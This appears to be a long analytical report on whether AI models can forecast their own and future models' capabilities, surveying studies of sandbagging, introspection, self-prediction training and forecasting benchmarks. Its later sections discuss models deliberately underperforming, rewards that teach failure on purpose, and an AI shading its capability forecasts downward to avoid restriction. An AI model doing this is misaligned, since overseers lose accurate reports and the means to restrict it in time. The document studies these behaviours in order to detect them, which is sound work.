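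Nobody appears to have run this test. The nearest evidence suggests that a model's network does represent the lock. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) built models with several kinds of lock that made them sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Early layers of the network encoded the intent to underperform along a single direction in its activations, and a later layer used it in settling on an answer. Interventions based on this finding brought out the hidden ability without changing the model's weights. So there is an internal signal that the model is withholding ability, at least in models built this way, but it need not indicate how well the model would otherwise do.

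Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's injection test on two large open models. A Qwen model reported an injected thought in 53.9% of coherent trials when the injection was at the most favourable layer, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Singh and colleagues' doubts about what models detect when they make such reports apply here too, but even a model that correctly reports that something is wrong may not know what it is.

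Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to put such information into words. They made hundreds of models with known implanted behaviours, including 28 that sandbagged, or underperformed under certain conditions, such as by answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. They trained one small add-on, called an adapter, that made each model describe its own behaviour. On two sandbagging models that the UK's AI Security Institute had built for a detection exercise, 33.0% of responses reported something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. The responses did not identify what the two models were withholding, and the adapter was not designed to predict a score.

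Locked models may also make the problem look easier than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that locked models' abilities may be easier to bring out than those of a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning.

### Describing a learned tendency

Some models can describe habits that nobody told them they had. Betley and colleagues showed this in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) by fine-tuning models on examples of a behaviour without naming it. A model trained to choose risky options called itself "risk-seeking" when asked how it decides between two lotteries. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models, changing only a small part of a single layer. In one, the model plays a game in which it tries to make another player say a secret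 word without saying it first.

| Trained behaviour | Example question | Answers that described it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky options | "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | "Do you write secure or insecure code?" | 85% |
| Making a player say "ring" | Which of ten words do you want the user to say? | 66% |
| Making a player say "spring" | The same, with a different list | 56% |

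The researchers reproduced nearly all of this by adding one fixed pattern, a steering vector, to the model's activations. The vectors for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and using either in the other's setting reduced the share of correct descriptions to between 10% and 22%. Models therefore do not seem to have a general ability to describe themselves that works across these settings.

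*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports Lindsey's injection experiments, interprets such results as a sign of privileged access. A simpler possibility is that a pattern pushing the model towards risk could affect both its choices and what it says about risk, without the model observing anything about itself. The questions also made the task easier, since many offered only two options and one stated that the model had been fine-tuned on lottery choices.

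The ability weakens when the behaviour depends on a trigger, as a locked capability does. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) cite a finding by Wang and colleagues that models' self-awareness is severely limited for behaviours hidden behind narrow triggers. One of Kutsyk and Zieliński's models answered in French only when a particular string appeared in the prompt. For each model, they trained a separate add-on that kept the hidden behaviour active in the network while the model answered general questions about itself. With these add-ons, the models reported all seven hidden behaviours in the study, whereas models using Shenoy's adapter missed some and reported wrong behaviours instead. But an auditor needs the model's fine-tuning data to build the add-on.

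Even a perfect description of a model's tendency would not predict a skill it has not yet shown. The model's statement that it writes insecure code describes what its training examples had in common. A tester interested in latent capability would want to know how often the model could write secure code under a different prompt, which the training examples do not show. A forecast must also estimate how well the model would do on tasks it has never attempted, while a description of a tendency only has to get the direction right.

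### Rates across many situations

Blandfort and Pawar suggest why models might report some facts about themselves but not others. The network may represent a property of a single answer, such as its second letter, while computing that answer, so training can teach the model to report it. A rate across many situations, such as accuracy on chemistry questions, follows from the weights as a whole, and no single computation represents it. Under this hypothesis, training could only teach the model to recall the rate as a memorised fact.

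Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning results fit this account. They trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. Training on rates improved the models' reports of rates but not their predictions from exact test items. Training on single prompts improved predictions about single prompts but not about general tendencies. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their reports partly described how they behaved before it. Blandfort and Pawar present the explanation as their interpretation of these results and did not test it by looking inside the networks.

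Bozoukov's steering vectors may fit this explanation too. A tendency that comes from a fixed pattern added to every computation is present whenever the model is asked about it, unlike a success rate. By the same reasoning, a password-locked model might be able to report that it is holding back, but not how many problems it would solve with the password. The direct test could check both.

A model with time to reason might get round the difficulty by imagining typical tasks, judging its chances on each and averaging them. But the imagined tasks may be a poor guide to its performance on real ones. Blandfort and Pawar had new scenarios written from descriptions of their evaluations and measured how models behaved in them. Behaviour in these scenarios had a correlation of only +0.14 with behaviour in the real evaluations, and +0.01 for accuracy on MMLU. For a latent capability, the model would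 also have to imagine having the missing tool or training.

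## Can models forecast what later models, including their successors, will be able to do?

When a model predicts how well it would do with a missing tool, it is still predicting what its own network will do, but a successor will have different weights and different training. Predicting what a successor will be able to do therefore mostly means forecasting AI research: which methods will work, how much computing power developers will use, and what they will decide to train. People can forecast these things too, and a model has no obvious advantage over them. Its clear disadvantage is that its training text stops at a knowledge cutoff, so it lacks information about later research unless someone supplies it.

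No published study seems to have tested a model's predictions of what its own successor will be able to do. The closest evidence concerns forecasts of scientific results, the best benchmark scores any system will reach, and the outcomes of small training experiments.

### Forecasting scientific results

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a test called CUSP from 4,760 results that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. The results span eight disciplines, and 1,141 are in AI. The researchers turned each result into up to four questions. One is a yes-or-no question about whether a method will achieve a stated result by a stated month. Another is a multiple-choice question about which of four technical approaches will achieve it. A third asks the model to propose its own method, and a fourth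 asks it to predict the month in which the result will become public.

The table shows how six models did on results that appeared after their cutoffs. Guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no questions and 25% on the choice of approach.

| Model | Cutoff | Yes or no | Choice of approach | Mean date error | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 2025 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 9.5 months late | 6.5 months late |
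| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jan 2025 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 12.6 months late | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | Jul 2024 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 15.7 months late | 10 months late |
| gpt-oss-20b | Jun 2024 | 52.6% | 46.6% | 25.6 months late | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | Dec 2023 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 4.9 months late | 4 months late |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 35.9 months late | 26 months late |

On the yes-or-no questions, every model scored below the 57% that always answering "no" would have achieved. GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 63.5% of the true claims and 60.3% of the false ones over the whole test, including results from before its cutoff, so its answers hardly depended on whether a claim was true. Its average stated confidence was 70%.

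These scores may understate the models' ability to forecast, however. The researchers made most false claims by slightly changing true ones. One true claim was that a thin film would block electromagnetic interference by about 70 decibels, and the false version said 75. To tell them apart, a model has to guess the exact result as well as the pace of the field. GPT-5.4 scored only 50.3% on results from before its cutoff, and only 59.9% on a sample of 500 results when it could search the whole web, including the original papers. Since it did this badly even when it could look up the answers, the questions are measuring something besides forecasting.

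The models were much better at picking the right approach from a list of options. But when GPT-5.4 had to propose a method without seeing any options, a smaller GPT model gave its proposals only 3.3 out of 10 for how well they matched the real one. A good idea of how an ability might arise could help evaluators decide what to test for, but they would also need to know when it will arise to have safeguards ready in time.

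### Why the dates run late

All six models predicted later dates than the true ones on average, but the way the researchers chose the questions would make even an unbiased forecaster look late. The test included only results that had appeared by March 2026, so it left out anything a model expected soon that hadn't happened by then.

Suppose several advances are each equally likely to arrive in any of the next 24 months, and a forecaster who knows this predicts the midpoint, 12.5 months from now, for each one. If researchers check after seven months and score only the advances that have arrived, those will have taken four months on average. The forecasts will then look 8.5 months too late, although the forecaster made no mistake. GPT-5.4's forecasts were scored under similar conditions, since the scored results all appeared within about seven months of its cutoff.

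The same problem affects a baseline that Wu and colleagues use, which always names the average date of the scored results. Nobody could have known that average in advance. Wu and colleagues scored each predicted date as e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so an exact answer gets 1 and an error of ten months gets 0.37. The baseline would have scored 0.857, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.270.

A fairer test would fix the questions beforehand and also count the advances that don't happen. Wu and colleagues began one, which they call the Time Capsule. In one question, they told the models that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of agents that operate computers, was 79.6% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is some evidence that the models really do underestimate the speed of progress,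 though the questions where progress was fast will always resolve first.

The averages also don't show how widely the dates varied. GPT-5.4's mean error was 9.5 months, but only 54% of its dates were within two years of the truth, so it probably gave some dates that were far too early as well as many that were far too late.

### AI results and benchmark scores

The models dated AI results more accurately than results in other fields. Their average date score for AI was 0.46, equivalent to a constant error of about eight months, while their scores for the other named disciplines ranged from 0.19 to 0.29. On the yes-or-no questions, they again averaged about 50% for AI, but they averaged 64% on questions about AI benchmarks. Benchmark scores may be easier to predict than a single discovery because they often follow a visible trend. However, these breakdowns by field include results from before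 the models' cutoffs, so the models may have remembered some of them.

The Time Capsule also asked the models to forecast the best score that any system would reach on several benchmarks. One was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions across many subjects. The record without tools was 56.8% in April 2026.

| Model | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 72% | 74% |
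| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 64% | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59% | 64% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68% | 70% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 65% | 68% |

Wu and colleagues did not score these forecasts, because none was due when they wrote. But DeepSeek R1 predicted that the record would fall from 64% to 62% between April and October 2027, which is impossible because a record can't fall. gpt-oss-20b made the same mistake when it forecast the record with tools, going from 75% to 73% before rising to 78%. These models seem to have produced each number separately instead of basing them all on a single expected trend.

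R1 was also inconsistent about dates. When asked whether a system with fewer than 355 billion parameters would reach particular scores on three benchmarks by August 2025, it answered yes with a confidence of 0.70. When asked for the date this would happen, it answered July 2026. GLM-4.5 reached those scores in August 2025, so the first answer was right and the second was eleven months late. A developer using R1 to decide when to introduce a safeguard would have got a different answer depending on how the question was worded.

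### Working from an old picture

A knowledge cutoff can give a model's forecast an outdated starting point. If the model's training text ends a year ago and it has no newer information, it may treat last year's best systems as current and predict abilities that already exist. Models can improve a lot in that year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a statistical extrapolation to estimate that the best models' yearly gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

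*LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial knowledge cutoff, possibly because different stages of training used text from different periods. Some models give a cutoff that is too early but also invent events from long after their training ended. Users therefore can't rely on a model's own account of how old its information is.

But missing information explains only part of the poor forecasts. Llama 3.3 has one of the oldest cutoffs in CUSP but the smallest date errors, largely because it repeatedly predicted dates around mid-2025, which happened to be close to many of the true ones. In the sample of 500 results, GPT-5.4 scored only slightly higher at dating results from before its cutoff (0.28) than later ones (0.24), even though its training data could have included the earlier results.

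Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with search. For results after its cutoff, searching only older material raised its date score from 0.24 to 0.31, and searching the whole web raised it to 0.75. They interpret the second increase as a measure of the model's weakness at forecasting. That is too harsh, because a model with unrestricted search can look up when the paper appeared, and even a perfect forecaster could not predict the date of an uncertain event that accurately.

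In practice, a developer would want to know how well a model forecasts when it has all the news up to the present. The OSWorld-Verified question came close to testing this because it stated the current record. The forecasts were still late, but this is only one question.

### Predicting training experiments

Building a new model takes many training experiments, so a model that could predict their results would have a better basis for forecasting its successor. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* tested whether models could predict experiment results in eight past data-science competitions, with tasks that included identifying dog breeds in photographs, predicting taxi fares and detecting toxic comments.

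On every task, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each started with a middling solution, proposed four changes to it, and then proposed two further changes to each of the four resulting solutions. That made 12 ideas per model per task, or 288 in all. The models were told to make half of the ideas worsen the score, so that the set would include plenty of failures. Each model wrote the code for its own ideas and trained each result once, within 15 minutes.

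Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the existing code and its score, the idea, and the exact change to the code. After dropping failed runs and unusable answers, the researchers had 269 ideas. They divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on that task to put all the tasks on the same scale.

| Predictor | Variance explained (R²) | Right direction | Predicted change per unit of actual change |
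|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

These predictions are good enough to help choose experiments. Under a simple statistical model, Opus's top-ranked idea would achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain, compared with 36% for Kimi's. More reasoning helped the three stronger models, raising Opus's score from 0.35 to 0.49, but made little difference to the other two.

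The predictions were much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Opus's predictions explained 94% of the variance for toxic comments but 39% for dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, Astra proposed a change that it expected to lower the score, and Opus agreed, predicting a fall of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00. Models also misjudge their own proposals. When the prompt asked for improvements, 88% of Fable's ideas raised the score, compared with 62% of Astra's and 52% of Kimi's.

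The study concludes that all five models underestimate the size of changes, since every number in the last column is below 1. But this is partly hindsight, as with the dates in CUSP, because the column shows how much of the actual change a model had predicted. A developer has only the prediction and needs to estimate the actual change from it. Dividing R² by the number in the last column gives the average actual change per unit of predicted change, which is 0.80 for Opus and 0.62 for Kimi. When Opus predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. Someone planning from these predictions should shrink them slightly, even though the largest changes will usually turn out larger than predicted.

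Two findings suggest that this skill might extend to predicting a successor's results. For 58 of 66 ideas, the results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other whichever of two models implemented the idea, so the outcome depends mainly on the idea, which the predictor can read. The models were also no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas. In addition, a model working inside an AI company might have records of past experiments, which improved such predictions in a study by Wang and colleagues that the paper cites.

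But these tasks were small, and none involved training a language model. Each idea ran only once, so some of the unexplained variance is random variation that no predictor could have foreseen. The study also did not test forecasts of the combined effect of a series of changes, and a new model is the result of such a series. Independent errors would partly cancel over many changes, but a shared mistake about how well a whole type of method works would build up. Even someone who forecast the training results accurately would still have to predict whether a better training score leads to an ability such as finding flaws in software.

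### How well people forecast AI

People have a mixed record on the same kind of question. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey in which 413 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Their median forecasts were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on public attention to AI. Respondents underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Some of the project's staff, who did well overall, overestimated progress on two other benchmarks, one for programming and one for AI research. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

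A large group of interested people can forecast most benchmarks reasonably well a year ahead, but this group underestimated progress on the benchmark most relevant to a restriction on hacking ability.

Longer forecasts are harder to judge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction and review, describes a large survey whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The same question had produced a date of 2060 in a survey one year earlier. Changes in wording can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show how well calibrated anyone is.

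Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with people on 100 AI results from CUSP. Both had the same background material, from searches limited to the period before the model's cutoff.

| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Choice of approach | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| Date score | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The people's scores show that the questions can be answered with some success, but the comparison favoured the people. They answered after many of the results had appeared. Although they were told to skip anything they recognised, they still knew roughly how AI had developed since. GPT-4o was also much older than the best models available.

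Models have done better in general forecasting. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested models on 464 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models appeared to have better Brier scores than the human crowd, but they were well behind a group of expert forecasters. Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may be closer to the experts. Even so, CUSP suggests that a good average across many kinds of events does not guarantee good forecasts of research, where a specific result may have few past cases to compare it with.

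### What a late forecast does to a restriction

Suppose a developer wants a restriction in place before its models cross a dangerous threshold, and the restriction takes 3 months to prepare. The models will cross the threshold in 6 months, but nobody knows this. The developer asks a model for the date. If the forecast is 9.5 months too late, which was GPT-5.4's average error, the model predicts a crossing in 15.5 months.

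Working back from that date, the developer starts preparing after 12.5 months and finishes after 15.5. The threshold was crossed at month 6, so the restriction arrives 9.5 months too late. Preparing faster would not help if the developer still aimed to finish on the forecast date, because it would just start later. To be ready in time, it needed to start by month 3.

GPT-5.4's average covers all the disciplines in CUSP, and the error for AI may be smaller. But in this example, any forecast more than 3 months late would still lead the developer to start preparing only after the threshold had been crossed.

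Subtracting 9.5 months from every forecast would fix this case, but the errors vary too much for that to work in general. The selection effect in CUSP makes an unbiased forecaster look late on events that arrive early. The example is still worrying, because a restriction is most likely to come too late when a threshold is crossed early.

A developer could ask for the probability that the crossing will happen before a restriction could be ready, rather than for a single date. In the earlier example, where an advance is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 24 months, there is a one-in-eight chance that it will arrive within the 3 months that the restriction needs. The developer may decide that this chance is enough reason to start immediately, even though the best single date is about a year away.

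## Can self-forecasts be made more accurate by training or scale?

The evidence on scale looks contradictory. In Kadavath and colleagues' study, the largest model was the best at estimating its chances of answering correctly. Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but they found no such trend in the Llama and GPT families. Blandfort and Pawar found no detectable gain in frontier models.

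These results need not conflict, because the studies measured different things. A model can forecast its success on trivia or programming better by learning, from any source, which questions are hard. Blandfort and Pawar mostly scored forecasts of conduct, such as giving in to pushback, and checked whether any improvement was specific to the model. The best evidence that scale improves self-knowledge is narrow. Larger models had an advantage in predicting their own short answers, while GPT-3.5 had almost none, and only the largest of Atkinson's Qwen models learned to describe its invented preferences. Scale seems to improve the general knowledge behind a forecast, but nobody has shown that it reliably improves a model's knowledge of its own abilities. A developer therefore can't assume that the next model will forecast better than the last.

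### How the training works

To train a model to predict its own behaviour, developers run it on many prompts, record what it does, and turn each result into a question with a known answer, such as "Would your reply to this prompt be an even number?" They then train the model on these question-answer pairs and test it on prompts not used in training. With 30,000 pairs, Binder and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the unused prompts from 32.6% to 49.4%.

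Two training methods are common. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the recorded answer. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answer and receives a reward based on how well that answer matches the record.

The final test should measure the behaviour again as well as the forecast, because training may have changed both.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stated confidence makes no difference to the reward, so the model has no reason to state it accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty based on the Brier score. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated probability, the reward is

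c − (q − c)².

If a model has a chance p of being right and states that chance as q, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². The first term grows as the model's answers improve, and the second is zero when q equals p, so the average reward is highest when the model answers as well as it can and states its true chance of being right.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty must have an upper limit. Suppose the penalty were logarithmic, −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated chance of being right. A model that had a 50% chance and said so would average 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or about −0.19. If it gave a deliberately wrong answer and stated 0%, it would score 0. Deliberate failure would score higher whenever the chance of success was below about 65%, so this reward could teach a model to fail on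 purpose and forecast the failure perfectly.

The Brier penalty substantially improved calibration while accuracy stayed high, including on types of questions not used in training. The method also beat separate classifiers that assigned confidence afterwards. Later work builds on the idea. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rewarding confidence as the leading approach, and encourages varied scores because models' scores tend to cluster around round numbers. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) treats stated confidence as unreliable and rewards a model when its correct answers agree with one another and its wrong ones differ.

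Most of this work either trains a model's confidence in an answer it has already produced or needs several answers to compare. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that none of the earlier reward methods trains an agent to predict whether it will eventually succeed at a long task. The Brier reward would work for forecasts if the model had to state q before starting. The obstacle is agent time, because each reward would then require a complete attempt. At 15 minutes per attempt, 30,000 examples would take 7,500 hours.

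### Nine kinds of question

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) is the broadest attempt to train self-prediction. Its benchmark has nine tasks, built on questions about mathematics, programming, safety and social bias. In several tasks, the model predicts how an edit to a prompt would affect its answer. In others, it predicts its full output, how often its code would use a certain feature, or how likely it is to answer correctly.

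Each task has a dummy predictor that uses the model's overall behaviour but ignores the particular example. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, a dummy that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time. The skill score is the model's score minus the dummy's, so 0 means the model did no better than the dummy.

The best of 18 models not trained for self-forecasting, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of only +0.147. Rankings differed between tasks and did not simply follow general capability. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem would not change their answers, but it changed them from 623 to 622 in at least nine of ten trials.

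The researchers used about 100 other datasets for training. A second language model proposed edits to the prompts, and the model being trained answered both the original and edited versions to show which edits changed its answer. The reinforcement learning reward was up to 1 for an accurate self-report, plus 0.5 for using the required format.

The table shows average skill before and after training on a mixture of tasks. The middle columns are calculated from the published results for each task. They leave out predicting the full output and writing an edit that would change the answer, the two tasks where the dummy scores zero by definition.

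| Model | All nine tasks, before | After | Seven tasks, before | After | Own accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | +0.092 | −0.104 | 0.000 | −0.048 | +0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.108 | +0.120 | −0.013 | −0.002 | −0.028 | −0.003 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.080 | +0.127 | −0.027 | −0.001 | +0.012 | −0.044 |

All three models improved overall with training, but on the seven tasks where the dummy's constant guess is informative, their average skill afterward was almost exactly zero, meaning that on average they did about as well as that guess. This improvement has some value because an untrained model may not predict its own average accurately, but a tester could learn the same average by running a sample of tasks.

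Although the average doesn't show it, all three models improved at choosing which of three edits was most likely to change their answer, with Llama going from −0.058 to +0.112. This task comes closest to testing predictions of latent capability, because it concerns behaviour under a prompt the model has not yet received. However, an edit can change an answer without improving it.

The result for models' predictions of their own accuracy is the most discouraging, because in the standard version of the task the model sees the correct answer and only has to predict whether its own answer would match. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 60% chance of matching the official answer on one question about social stereotypes, then chose a different option in all five attempts. Even when Zeng and colleagues trained the three open models on this task alone, the models' skill stayed slightly below zero.

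Some of the improvement in raw scores also came from better formatting. The benchmark gives unreadable responses the worst possible score. Before training, GPT-OSS sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning and never answered. Zeng and colleagues attribute 88% of Qwen's raw-score gain to better self-reports, but only 45% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-OSS's.

Training on one task often helped with others, though unevenly. Training to predict an agent's behaviour in long conversations improved Llama and GPT-OSS on the nine short tasks but made Qwen worse at them. Supervised fine-tuning transferred badly. After Llama was fine-tuned only to predict how often edits would change its answers, it produced gibberish on some other tasks and scored lower overall than before.

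The gains did not clearly depend on privileged access either. Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although between Qwen and GPT-OSS, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did.

### Learning from 160 examples

Training may need far less data if the model already has the relevant information. Zhang and colleagues argue this about predicting an AI judge's scores. In their method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, the model writes an answer and then rates it from 0 to 9 on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness.

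The method alternates between two phases. In the first, reinforcement learning rewards both good answers and accurate self-ratings. In the second, the researchers replace the model's ratings with the judge's and train the model only on those numbers. They repeat the cycle 15 times because the first phase changes the model's answers, which would otherwise leave its ratings out of date.

On one test set, agreement with the judge rose from 0.632 to 0.731, where 1 is perfect. The score is based on squaring one minus the average miss, with the miss expressed as a fraction of the nine-point range, so the typical miss fell from roughly 1.8 points to 1.3. Reinforcement learning alone reached 0.675 using about 5,000 examples. The gains also held when two other AI models acted as judges.

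The result suggests that training self-rating takes few resources, but it doesn't show the same for forecasting. The model rates an answer it has already written, and the target is another model's rating of that answer. Zhang and colleagues tested only two small models, with one training run per condition.

### Training changes the behaviour it describes

Training a model to predict its own success rate can change that rate, because the training alters the same network that does the tasks. Suppose a model succeeds at 40% of a set of tasks, and its developer trains it to predict 40%. If the training also raises the success rate to 50%, the prediction matches the model's performance before training but is now 10 points too low.

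Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. The developer needs a number x such that training the model to predict a success rate of x leaves it with that success rate. One way to look for x is to train the model to predict some rate, measure its new success rate, go back to the original model, train it to predict the measured rate, and repeat.

Whether repeated rounds of training make a forecast more accurate depends on how strongly the forecast affects performance. A model that has learned to expect failure might, for example, give up sooner. Suppose that raising the forecast the model is trained to give by one point changes its success rate by k points. If the error is 10 points after the first round, it is 10k after the second and 10k² after the third.

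- If k is 0, training moves success to 50% whatever number the model learns, so the second round gives an accurate report.
- If k is 0.3, the success rate goes from 50% to 53% to 53.9% and settles at about 54.3%, with the report catching up.
- If k is 1, the report stays 10 points behind in every round until the success rate nears its limit.
- If k is −1.2, the report is too low, then too high, and the errors grow.

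In this simple model, repeated rounds converge only if k is between −1 and 1. If the developer instead keeps training the latest version, the error in each round equals the amount that round changed the success rate, so the report becomes accurate only when the success rate stops changing.

Blandfort and Pawar measured this effect in four models, using a bias towards saying yes. They compared how often a model endorsed a behaviour when endorsing it meant answering "yes" and when it meant answering "no". They trained each model on records of its own answers, then measured its behaviour again. The table shows correlations between each model's predictions and its behaviour on 40 categories excluded from training. Drift is how much training changed the behaviour itself.

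| Model | Fit before training | After training, fit to new behaviour | After training, fit to old behaviour | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

Every model predicted itself better after training. When a model's behaviour hardly changed, its predictions fitted the old and new behaviour equally well. Qwen's predictions fitted its old behaviour better, which is an example of the fixed-point problem. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, also partly predicts its old behaviour, but the correlations they report suggest the opposite. Correlations would miss the error in the 40% example anyway, because they stay the same when every category shifts by 10 points. The experiment covered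 only one round, so it does not show whether predictions and behaviour would converge over repeated rounds.

Training can also raise a model's self-forecasting score by making its behaviour more typical, and so easier to predict. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after training. Predictions of Llama's behaviour based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.13, so over half of the gain may have come from this change in behaviour.

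Drift is not always a problem. Zeng and colleagues used labels from before training and found that updating them during training didn't help. In reinforcement learning on one task, every updating schedule they tried lowered the AUROC, from 0.70 to between 0.51 and 0.67. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's answers by further training, its forecasts matched the new answers better than the old ones. A forecast can follow such changes if the network works it out afresh each time instead of recalling a memorised success rate.

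### Corrections go out of date

Even if the reports eventually match the behaviour, the next update can separate them again. The same is true of recalibration.

The terminal-task results from Suvarna and colleagues show how inaccurate a correction to a model's forecasts can become after further training. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts on the easier set were 38 points too high, so a tester would have learned to subtract 38 points. Tmax-9B, the version with further training, predicted 77% and achieved 55%. Subtracting 38 points would have given 39%, which is 16 points too low.

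The outdated correction makes the error smaller but turns an overestimate into an underestimate. For a developer deciding whether to restrict a dangerous capability, a small underestimate may be worse than a larger overestimate. While a capability is rising, corrections and memorised success rates will tend to produce underestimates, unless the model's raw forecasts rise as fast as its performance.

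Developers need to measure a model's capabilities again after every update. For latent capabilities, this means repeating the search for better prompts and tools, because an update may change which ones work. A developer could also train a model to forecast its successor's capabilities more accurately, using the results of earlier successors, but would have only a handful of examples.

### Whoever trains the report chooses what it says

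The second phase of Self-Evaluation Elicitation trains only the self-ratings. The same technique could presumably teach a model to rate itself two points lower while its answers stayed just as good, so someone who read only the answers would not notice the change.

Training labels can mislead even if all of them are true. A developer might measure how often the model succeeds in a single attempt without tools, then train it to report that rate. The rate would be correct for those conditions but far too low for an attacker with good tools and many attempts. A developer who hoped to avoid a restriction would have a reason to choose such conditions.

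An outside tester could expose a model's false report about its performance on present tasks by running new tasks, but a low forecast of latent capability is much harder to disprove. Unless outsiders can inspect the training labels and how the developer obtained them, a trained self-forecast of latent capability deserves about as much trust as the developer's own estimate.

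## Could a system shade its forecast to avoid being restricted?

An AI system, like its developer, may gain from a low forecast of its capabilities. If a high forecast would lead people to limit the system's tools or delay its release, a system that prefers to remain unrestricted has a reason to shade its forecast downward. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) publicly describes the stronger protections that followed from Astra's Critical rating, so any model trained on later text can learn of the link between ability and restriction.

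A forecast that is too low doesn't by itself show strategy, because the system may not know what it can do or may have a trained habit of modesty or denial. Such a habit would produce the same low answer even if nothing depended on it. A system misreports strategically only if it lowers its forecast because of what a high one would lead to. This requires its forecast to change with the consequences, but doesn't require the system to be conscious or to plan far ahead.

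### Telling ignorance, habit and strategy apart

An evaluator could tell these causes apart by collecting the same forecasts under different conditions. The table shows the results to expect from each cause. These expectations are inferences, and no published study has included all of the checks.

| Check | Ignorance | Habit | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High forecasts stop leading to restriction | No change | Little change | Forecasts rise |
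| The threshold for restriction moves from 50% to 60% | No change | No change | Forecasts just under 50% move towards 60% |
| The question is about a similar system | About as low | Higher | Higher, if only the system's own forecast has consequences |
| Ranking of tasks by chance of success | Often poor | Can be good | Can be good |

If forecasts rise when the restriction is removed, the evaluator has good evidence of strategy, but if they stay low, the system may not have believed that the restriction was gone. Models sometimes notice that they are being tested. According to Forkast, a news site, the evaluation company Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

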